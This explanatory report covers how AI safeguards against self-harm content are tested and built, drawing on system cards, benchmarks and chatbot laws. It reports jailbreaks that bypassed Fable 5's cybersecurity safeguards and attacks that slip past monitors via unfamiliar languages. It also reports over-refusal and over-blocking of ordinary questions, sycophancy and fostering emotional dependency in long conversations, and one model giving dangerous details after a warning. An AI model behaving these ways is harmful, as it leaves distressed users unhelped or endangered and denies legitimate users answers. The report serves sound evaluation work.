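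How strong guardrails on self-harm look depends on the test. In Anthropic's single-turn tests, Fable 5.1's failure rate on self-harm is only about an eighth of its overall rate. In multi-turn tests without a system prompt, the same model fails 40% of the self-harm conversations. HarmBench has no self-harm topic, and AISI's timings don't include a separate figure for it.

For Fable 5.1, the type of test affects scores much more than the topic does. With no system prompt, its self-harm score is about 39 points lower for whole conversations than for single requests. Its three published single-turn topic scores span only about four points. Part of the 39-point gap comes from stricter grading of conversations, but ranking self-harm by only one type of test would still be very incomplete.

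Much of the disagreement about which topics are weakly guarded could therefore come from differences between the tests. The gap AISI found between biology and other topics is harder to explain this way, because one team used the same measure on the same model. Differences between the requests could still account for some of the gap, but probably not for a factor of 30, particularly as Davies attributes it to developers investing specifically in safeguards against some misuse requests.

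Biology may not be better protected than other topics at every developer. Davies reports that some recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, and AISI specifies that this comparison was on biological misuse. Jailbreaking the less protected models on biology therefore took only about three times as long as jailbreaking the model with the 30-fold gap on other topics.

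## Why do developers protect some topics more than others?

AISI attributes most of the unevenness to how much time and money companies put into building, testing and deploying guardrails. Companies concentrate that effort on misuse that could cause mass harm. Protection also depends on how many legitimate users a block would turn away. Self-harm is also difficult because the developer has to teach the model what to do instead of flatly refusing.

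### Where the effort goes

AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a standard capability test and their resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if the attacker writes in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

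Developers therefore have to add protection deliberately, and a monitor built for biological weapons does not protect against fraud. Companies also choose which systems get their best safeguards. AISI has worked with the top developers to test their safeguards, but it gives no figures for what they spent, so its explanation is an informed judgement.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* provides more direct evidence by comparing the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an October version updated to handle sensitive conversations better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the score for emotional reliance on the chatbot rose from 0.507 to 0.976. The score for self-harm intent started much higher and rose from 0.874 to 0.933. Most topics outside the update's focus gained 0.08 or less, and the extremism score fell slightly. The tests were new and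 deliberately hard, but the gain of 0.65 in mental health over seven weeks still suggests that the low initial score reflected a lack of earlier work on the topic more than a limit on what the model could learn.

Developers follow formal risk policies for much of this work. Under its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks, OpenAI adds safeguards in any area where it rates a model's capability "High". It gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 that rating for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends the rating to cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model then reached the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity, and OpenAI strengthened its protections again.

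The only other area rated in the GPT-5.6 card is AI self-improvement. Self-harm has no rating there, and it would fit poorly into a system based on capability. A model becomes more dangerous on biology as it learns more biology, but it can harm a person in crisis without expert knowledge, by agreeing that things are hopeless.

The same emphasis appears in a scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that got a model to give harmful advice about self-harm would probably score low on the first two criteria, even if it contributed to a death.

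### The cost of a wrong flag

AISI also suggests that a topic with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking it hinders fewer people.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. A developer runs it on a million messages about each of two topics. On one topic, 0.1% of the messages are harmful, and on the other, 10% are.

| | 0.1% harmful | 10% harmful |
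|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 950 | 95,000 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 5,000 |
| Acceptable messages | 999,000 | 900,000 |
| Acceptable messages flagged | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 91% |

The classifier is equally accurate on both topics and wrongly flags between 9,000 and 10,000 people on each. On the topic with little harmful traffic, those people outnumber the harmful messages it catches by more than ten to one. On the other topic, that ratio is reversed.

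For even half of the flags on the first topic to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to below 0.1% without missing any more harmful messages, which is a much harder engineering problem. The developer could instead make the classifier less sensitive, but then some of the 950 harmful messages would get through.

The system's response to a flag matters just as much. If it only shows a helpline banner, as claude.ai does for self-harm, ten false alarms for each real case may be acceptable. If it blocks the answer, the same ratio could make the product useless for students, nurses and bereaved relatives. A developer might therefore only show a banner for self-harm but block flagged answers on biological weapons, even if its classifiers for both are equally good.

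### Biology and cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5

For some time, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, a subject with few legitimate uses. By the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and about how much practical science its models could now do. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed sophisticated protein models without being explicitly trained for the task.

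According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and a less capable Claude model answered them instead. Anthropic chose this because it thought misuse could be catastrophic, and because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. AISI's point about topics where blocking disrupts few legitimate uses can't explain the choice, since biology has an enormous number of them.

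Many of the wrong blocks were intentional. Anthropic gives its classifiers what it calls a safety margin, which means they also block requests that are probably harmless and allow only those that look clearly safe. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that only slightly fools the classifier may unlock only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any earlier launch. In the month before release, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

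The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so wrong blocks were even rarer overall, but they must have been far more common among people asking about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards, that some sessions stopped mid-task, and that the over-blocking became a running joke.

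In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology-related handovers to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could answer everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, while requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

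That figure also gives a rough idea of how often the original classifier was wrong. Of every 100 biology requests it had handed over, Anthropic later decided that Fable 5 could answer about 85. At most about 15 were therefore requests Anthropic still wanted to block, which is not far from the 9% in the invented example. This estimate assumes that the new classifier misses few of the requests the old one was right to catch. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new one would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests.

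In cybersecurity, by contrast, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the launch. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's best public model had been off the market for almost three weeks because of one jailbreak of doubtful severity. This gives developers good reason to over-protect cybersecurity, regardless of how dangerous a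 particular request is.

Handing requests to a weaker model wouldn't work nearly as well for self-harm as for biology. It makes sense for biology because a weaker model can give an attacker less useful information, and a student sent to it by mistake loses fairly little. A person in crisis gains nothing from a less capable model, which might well handle the conversation worse.

### A different answer for each topic

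Safety training can treat topics differently too, by teaching the model different kinds of response.

In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described a method that OpenAI had developed for this. They wrote an example policy with four topics: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each topic had categories of request, and each category called for one of three responses:

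- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help
- **Soft refusal:** a more careful response that, for self-harm, acknowledges the user's emotional state but declines to give methods
- **Comply:** a full and helpful answer

Forbidden requests on the first three topics got a hard refusal. On self-harm, people who expressed a wish to hurt themselves or asked for instructions or encouragement got a soft refusal. The model was supposed to comply with requests about recovery, statistics and other neutral material, and with requests for fiction or other third-person content about self-harm. The policy was only an example, but it shows why reframing is hard to rule out. Because it allowed fiction, the model had to judge whether a request really belonged in that category.

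To train the model, Mu and colleagues broke each ideal response into simple statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". Another language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a given answer. The training system then combined these probabilities with an ordinary score for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

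The weights depended on the desired type of response, so an answer that earned a high reward for a request about crime could earn a low one for a message about self-harm. Written rules also avoided a problem with human raters, who fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some raters preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

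The researchers' human evaluation compared the rule-based method with training on human-labelled safety data. The model trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The rule-based model avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and refused 3% of acceptable requests. Of the 353 requests in that evaluation, 283 should have been answered and 70 called for a hard refusal. None called for a soft refusal, so the result doesn't show how well the method worked for people in distress.

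Mu and colleagues found that with the default settings, the model's soft refusals, which are meant to decline supportively, often had the wrong style. The training set contained 513 requests calling for a soft refusal, 2,679 calling for a hard refusal and 2,679 that the model should answer. Only self-harm requests called for soft refusals, while three other topics called for hard ones. When the researchers increased the share of soft-refusal requests to roughly match the acceptable ones, the style improved without hurting the other safety results. The model had responded worse to self-harm requests largely because it had fewer examples to learn from, which can happen without anyone deciding that self-harm matters less.

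OpenAI has since moved away from sorting requests into those to refuse and those to answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that such sorting makes a model depend too much on how a request sounds. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two versions of a technical question about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

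Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. For each answer, one score from 0 to 1 measures how well it follows the safety policy and another measures how helpful it is, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer to a borderline question scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. An answer that gives general information but leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the partial answer. An answer that scores 0 for safety earns no reward, however helpful it is.

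Helpfulness here includes support for the user's wellbeing, so a caring reply to someone in distress can earn a high reward even if it withholds what they asked for. In principle, the formula could produce a supportive refusal without a separate response type. The topic still matters because each safety category has its own written specification of which answers are safe.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers read both models' answers to requests about illicit behaviour and judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The gain in safety was modest, but it came with a large gain in helpfulness, which safety training usually reduces.

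The failures were also milder. When GPT-5's reasoning version, which was trained with safe completions, gave an unsafe answer on biology, the answer posed moderate or high harm 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may explain only part of the difference.

The larger automated test used about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT traffic. Its results cover illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on that topic. A partial answer is a natural compromise for a chemistry question, but in a conversation about suicide even general information might be wrong to give, depending on who is asking.

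OpenAI now also trains its models to read context on this topic. In its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. A separate model writes them in rare, high-risk cases, and the system keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI reports that the updates improved safe responses on self-harm by 50% in long single conversations, and by 39% when the risk was spread over several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. It doesn't give starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

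Self-harm and harm to others in this case received a safeguard before other topics did. OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. "More protected" can therefore mean different things, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra reflect. One test uses a fixed set of jailbreak attempts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, where the main worry is a determined attacker. Another uses difficult self-harm conversations to check whether the model notices a risk that isn't clear from any single message. A good result on those conversations wouldn't show that the model can withstand deliberate attempts to get round it.

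### What the companion chatbot laws require

Legal pressure could change how developers divide their effort among topics. Two US states now have laws on how companion chatbots handle suicide and self-harm, and both focus on what happens when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include referring those users to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

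California's requirements are more detailed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details online. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

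The law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes customer-service bots and certain video-game characters and voice assistants. Some general-purpose chatbots might well qualify, although the law doesn't name any.

Neither law sets a standard for robustness. Operators don't have to show that their safeguards still work after a user reframes a request or talks to the chatbot for hours, and no minimum test score applies. California's law comes closer because it requires operators to maintain a protocol meant to prevent harmful content as well as respond to distress, but it doesn't specify how well the protocol has to work. In New York, a court could perhaps decide that "reasonable efforts" include testing, but the law doesn't explicitly require it.

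An earlier version of the California bill required operators to undergo regular third-party audits and post a summary of the findings on their websites, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support because of changes made to it.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because it leaves out everyone the system failed to detect. An operator that issued 10,000 referrals might have caught nearly every user at risk or only half of them. It could also raise the number by making its classifier more sensitive, without changing the chatbot's answers. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation,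 which could improve detection, but it doesn't require operators to report how many cases they miss.

These laws give companies a clear reason to build detection and referral, but a weaker one to make the model's refusals more reliable. Lawsuits over users' deaths and newer legislation may add pressure to improve those refusals. In September 2026, California enacted further child-protection laws. They penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), and limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, so shorter sessions might prevent some failures even if the guardrails stayed the same.

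## Can caution about suicide and self-harm itself be a failure?

A chatbot can avoid giving dangerous information about suicide and still fail the person using it. It may refuse a question it should have answered, pull back from someone who has just confided in it, or reply kindly without saying where to find help. A test that checks only for harmful output would pass all of these replies. These failures also need different fixes, since a model that answers more questions won't necessarily give a distressed person a helpline number.

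### Refusing an acceptable question

Models sometimes refuse safe requests because the wording sounds dangerous. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains safe questions of this kind, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and unsafe ones for contrast. A model that declines the computer question is probably reacting to the word "kill". Suicide is a harder subject because alarming words and real danger often occur together.

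Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, describes a late-2024 test of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from statistics to requests for therapeutic guidance. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves, and the researchers used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels.

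The researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times and classified all 9,000 replies. A reply was "direct" if it gave specific information that answered the question, and "nondirect" if it deflected, generalised or refused. The table shows the share of direct replies at three of the five levels.

| Clinicians' rating | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 25% |
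| High risk | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT and Claude handled questions at the extremes of risk as the clinicians would have wanted, but still answered most of the high-risk questions. Gemini was cautious with almost all questions. It answered the safest ones, such as those about suicide statistics, only slightly more often than the high-risk ones.

ChatGPT made both kinds of mistake. It often answered questions about how lethal different methods are, yet frequently gave no direct answer to low-risk therapeutic questions, such as a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Making it more cautious about the whole subject would have reduced the first problem but worsened the second. When it suggested a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988.

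The thirty questions average six for each of the five levels, so a chatbot's treatment of a single question could move a level's percentage by about 17 points. Asking each question 100 times doesn't reduce that effect. The clinicians also rated only the danger of answering, not the danger of refusing, which was probably the greater risk for the person who wanted online resources.

Recent Claude models almost never refuse acceptable questions about self-harm in Anthropic's tests. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of them, and the other three models available there refused between 0.43% and 0.45%. All four refused less without the system prompt, with Fable 5.1's rate falling to zero, so the prompt seems to make each model slightly more cautious.

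These rates can't show how much Claude has improved since the RAND study. Anthropic counts a refusal only when the model declines to engage, so a vague reply that RAND would have called nondirect might not count. Anthropic also measures over-refusal on requests it has already classed as benign, including some about suicide prevention research. In the RAND study, the chatbots were most inconsistent on questions between the extremes, where a good answer is much less obvious.

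OpenAI and Google publish related figures, but these don't measure how often models are too cautious about suicide and self-harm. The main metric in OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations measures whether the model avoided disallowed output, so a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, in 2025 OpenAI raised the share of suicide-related answers that followed its rules from 77% to 91%. The remaining 9% isn't an over-refusal rate either, because an answer could break the rules by giving too much help or too little support. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card describes "low unjustified refusals" overall, but it gives its safety scores as changes from an earlier model.

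### Withdrawing from someone in distress

We can infer little from a low over-refusal rate about how a model treats someone who hasn't asked a question. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a person gradually reveals that they may be at risk. They tested OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the help of 43 US therapists and trainees.

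The therapists played fictional clients. Each message revealed one of seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital, so that all seven had come out by the end of the conversation. There were five clients, each with the risk factors in a different random order, and the therapists put every statement into their own words. They then marked whether OLMo's reply did any of five things:

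- named the risk
- expressed empathy
- encouraged the person to seek support
- gave a specific resource, such as a hotline
- invited the person to keep talking about it

Across 829 replies, OLMo nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek some kind of support. But only 41% of replies pointed to a specific resource, and 14% invited the person to continue the conversation. Invitations also became rarer in later turns. When the latest message was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh (95% interval 0.1% to 3.5%).

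Over the same seven turns, OLMo became more likely to name the risk explicitly, so it was noticing the danger as the signs accumulated, but it did less to keep the person talking. Judd and colleagues think that someone who came to a chatbot because they couldn't confide in the people around them may experience this as stigma and be less willing to seek help again.

The cause of the decline is less certain. Each message both lengthened the conversation and added a risk factor, so the study can't separate the two effects. OLMo might have stopped inviting replies in any seven-turn conversation, whatever the topic. The decline was also only about four percentage points, because invitations were rare from the start. For someone using OLMo, that low starting rate may matter more than the decline.

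Judd and colleagues tested only one model, which performs about as well on academic tests as GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, which at least gives users a chance to keep talking about the subject.

A chatbot can also withdraw much more abruptly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a crisis-support test from the company Scale AI, found that one model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. A test that rewards refusals would count these empty replies as successes. The filter also responded to the wrong signal, silencing the model in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

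### A kind reply with no route to help

DistressBench grades what a reply does for the person. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, most of them one or three messages long. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria, which a language model drafted and the clinicians then revised heavily, rewording 88.5% of the drafts. The clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. Three judge models vote on whether the final reply meets each criterion, and the score is:

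score = total weight of the criteria the reply meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts, and a clinician wants the reply to provide a crisis line (20 points), recognise the risk (15), show warmth (10) and avoid harmful content (5). A warm, harmless reply that recognises the risk but gives no crisis line scores 30/50, or 60%. A one-line refusal that meets only the last criterion scores 5/50, or 10%. A test that checked only for harmful output would give both replies the same result.

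The median score among 25 models was 71.4%, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Example replies written by the clinicians scored 98.7%, although the clinicians could see the criteria while writing. Models did best on criteria that mostly require them to avoid something.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
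| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The low score for de-escalation is more worrying than the very poor score for disclaimers, which is the least persuasive result in the table. The instructions for drafting the criteria required a disclaimer criterion for every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it, and the clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had met it.

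Rein and colleagues then looked only at replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis. Of these, 35.3% still missed at least one resource step that the clinician had asked for. The lowest rate for any model was 15.9%.

Of the 200 failures the researchers examined, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, so the result doesn't mean that a third of people in crisis would receive no referral. The rest of the shortfall was mostly generic or incomplete guidance. If the sample is typical, the model recognised the crisis but offered no route to help in about 2% of cases (0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 0.019). In some of the longer conversations, the model had mentioned help earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one the judges scored.

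Urgency made little difference to the average score, which was 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when they were already acting on it. A crisis counsellor would presumably respond quite differently to those two people.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise a better reply. They showed 22 models their own earlier replies next to replies that met a criterion the originals had missed. In cases making up 85% of the lost weight, the model didn't choose the reply that met the criterion when simply asked which message was better, but could identify it once told the criterion. The model couldn't tell the two replies apart in cases making up only 4% of the lost weight. Where the original reply had left out resources, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended the omission.

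So teaching models to detect distress more accurately may not reduce missing referrals much. Developers would have to train them towards the clinicians' standard, assuming the clinicians are right about what each conversation needed. Reply length confounds the comparison, though, because the models also tended to favour longer replies.

Length also makes the main scores harder to interpret, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan requires a longer reply, but the test doesn't measure whether someone in acute distress would read 747 words.

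*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), a study in *JMIR Mental Health*, shows that ranking models only by how rarely they cause harm can be misleading. Five models answered about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets, and a judge model scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Harmful replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 4.94 |
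| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 4.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 4.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.72 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 4.75 |

GPT-4o mini had the second-lowest rate of harmful replies but the lowest average score. When people disclosed a crisis, it often said it was sorry they felt this way but couldn't provide the help they needed, then suggested a mental health professional in general terms. Such replies usually scored 3. GPT-4o mini also judged the replies, so favouritism towards its own can't explain its last place.

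The averages look high partly because 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. On messages about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o mini averaged only 3.67. GPT-5 nano did much better by giving specific resources, such as helplines for the user's region, and simple ways to cope in the moment. DeepSeek's replies were mostly appropriate but had little warmth.

Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, often began with a brief warning and then gave the dangerous details anyway, so someone reading only the first sentence might have thought the reply was cautious. Its replies to messages about self-harm were harmful 17.5% of the time.

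These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and all are now at least a year old. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The newer models connected users to human support significantly more often than models such as GPT-4o, and they almost never encouraged or assisted suicide. Mpathic, a startup that helps AI companies test their models, still found the general pattern seen in DistressBench. GeekWire reports that leading models usually avoided harm and often noticed distress, but their replies fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis.

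### Refer the person, or keep talking?

Nobody in this debate objects to giving a person at risk a crisis line number, but people disagree about what a chatbot should do when the person continues the conversation after getting it.

One answer is that a chatbot should stop discussing the crisis and keep directing the person to human help. Arnaiz-Rodriguez recommends "stringent refusal and redirection policies", along with conservative answers and referrals that fit the situation. General-purpose chatbots are not designed or regulated as therapy, and even a rare harmful reply can be catastrophic. Common Sense Media (2025), a US group that reviews technology for families, judged four leading chatbots fundamentally unsafe for the full range of young people's mental health conditions, although they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. Illinois has prohibited AI from providing mental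 health services.

Some of the best evidence for this position comes from long conversations. Alongside the main test, Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers looked for failures in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of them. The model became sycophantic in 15, meaning that it flattered or agreed with the user to keep their approval, and encouraged emotional dependency in ten. Because the testers were trying to cause these failures, the numbers don't estimate how often they happen to ordinary users, but they do show that a model can talk with someone for a long time and make things worse.

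Sympathy can weaken a referral. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, in replies that also directed them to human support. A person already reluctant to call a hotline may remember the part of the reply that agreed with them.

The clinical case for continuing the conversation starts with evidence that talking about suicide isn't dangerous in itself. Judd and colleagues cite a review that found that asking people about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They also cite a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. Suicidal impulses can be brief, so continued conversation may help someone get through the most dangerous period. It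 may also encourage an isolated person to keep seeking help.

A referral is also of limited use if nobody is available to see the person. Nearly half the world's population lives in a country with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, according to Arnaiz-Rodriguez. A crisis line can help without a psychiatrist, but it doesn't replace ongoing treatment.

The research behind the clinical argument predates today's chatbots, and a clinician can do things that a chatbot can't, such as examine the person, arrange another appointment or involve the family. The research is good evidence against changing the subject when someone mentions suicide, but much weaker evidence for letting a distressed person talk to a chatbot for hours, the situation in which the long test conversations went wrong.

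The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. A chatbot could ask directly about suicidal thoughts, give a specific route to help, and keep responding while the person decides whether to use it, without presenting itself as a substitute for that help. OLMo usually encouraged people to seek help but didn't invite them to keep talking, while many of the DistressBench models responded warmly but were vague about where to find help.

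Deciding how long the chatbot should continue if the person refuses every referral is much harder. Judd and colleagues had therapists judge the replies, and Rein and colleagues used simulated conversations. Neither study followed real users to see whether they called anyone, so a developer can't use the results to decide when a chatbot should stop.

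## Why can a model that refuses at first still produce harmful output later?

With no system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.30% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations. The claude.ai system prompt raised this to 94%. The other Claude models in Anthropic's September 2026 system card also did worse in conversations than on single messages.

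| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Whole conversations, no system prompt | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) | not available |

Without a system prompt, every model scored between 30 and 46 points lower on conversations than on single messages. Mythos 5 scored best on single messages and worst on conversations, while Sonnet 5 scored worst on single messages and second best on conversations. The margins of error on the conversation scores are too wide to show that the two abilities conflict, but the single-message scores are not useful for judging which of these models handles conversations better.

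### What a failed conversation contains

A conversation can fail without containing any dangerous information. Anthropic's reviewers credited Fable 5.1 with distinguishing suicidal thoughts from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die. They also noted that it didn't promise users that a crisis line would never contact the emergency services. Such a promise would contain no information about self-harm methods, but a caller who believed it might feel betrayed if an ambulance arrived, and might not call again.

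The reviewers also saw Fable 5.1 suggest substitutes for self-harm less often than Mythos 5 did. Some people recommend these substitutes as a safer way to cope, but clinicians disagree about them, and Anthropic says research hasn't shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. Reviewers could mark a model down for suggesting one, even if the suggestion was meant to help.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the failed conversations were of this kind and how many gave a user real help with self-harm. The 60% score covers both refusals that weakened and replies that were clumsy from the start, so it doesn't measure how often a refusal gave way.

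### Small risks over many turns

Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. A conversation passes only if every reply in it passes, so a small risk on each turn adds up. Suppose a model handles each message safely 99.3% of the time, and its chance of failing is the same on every turn, whatever happened earlier. Its chance of getting through 20 turns without a failure is:

0.993²⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

That is well below 99.3% but far above 60%. At the same rate, the chance of passing would fall to 60% after about 73 turns.

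Turns in a real conversation aren't independent. A model that misreads a user once will probably misread the same user again, which concentrates the failures in fewer conversations and raises the score. Spreading the failures as widely as possible can't lower the score much. If each of 20 turns fails 0.7% of the time, at most 20 × 0.7% = 14% of conversations can contain a failure, and only if no conversation contains two. That is well below the 40% of conversations that Fable 5.1 failed.

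The margins of error don't explain the gap either. Fable 5.1 fails on 1.04% of single messages at the pessimistic end of the margin, and at that rate at most about 21% of 20-turn conversations could contain a failure. But it fails in 26% of conversations even at the optimistic end. Unless the test conversations were much longer than 20 turns, either the model's replies fail more often inside a conversation or the graders count more things as failures there.

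Both are likely. After a refusal, the simulated user tries to get past it in the next message, so later messages should be harder than a typical message from the single-turn test, where the user gets only one try.

Grading is also stricter for conversations. For instance, Fable 5.1's remarks that self-harm can bring relief might pass in a single answer but count against the model in a conversation.

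A tester could estimate how much the grading matters by applying the conversation rubric to the single answers. If Fable 5.1's score on those fell from 99% to 80%, the stricter rubric would account for about half of the 39-point gap. The tester could also take the message that preceded each failure and send it to the model on its own. If the model then handled it well, something earlier in the conversation must have contributed to the failure. (Some messages would make no sense alone, so this would work only for part of the set.)

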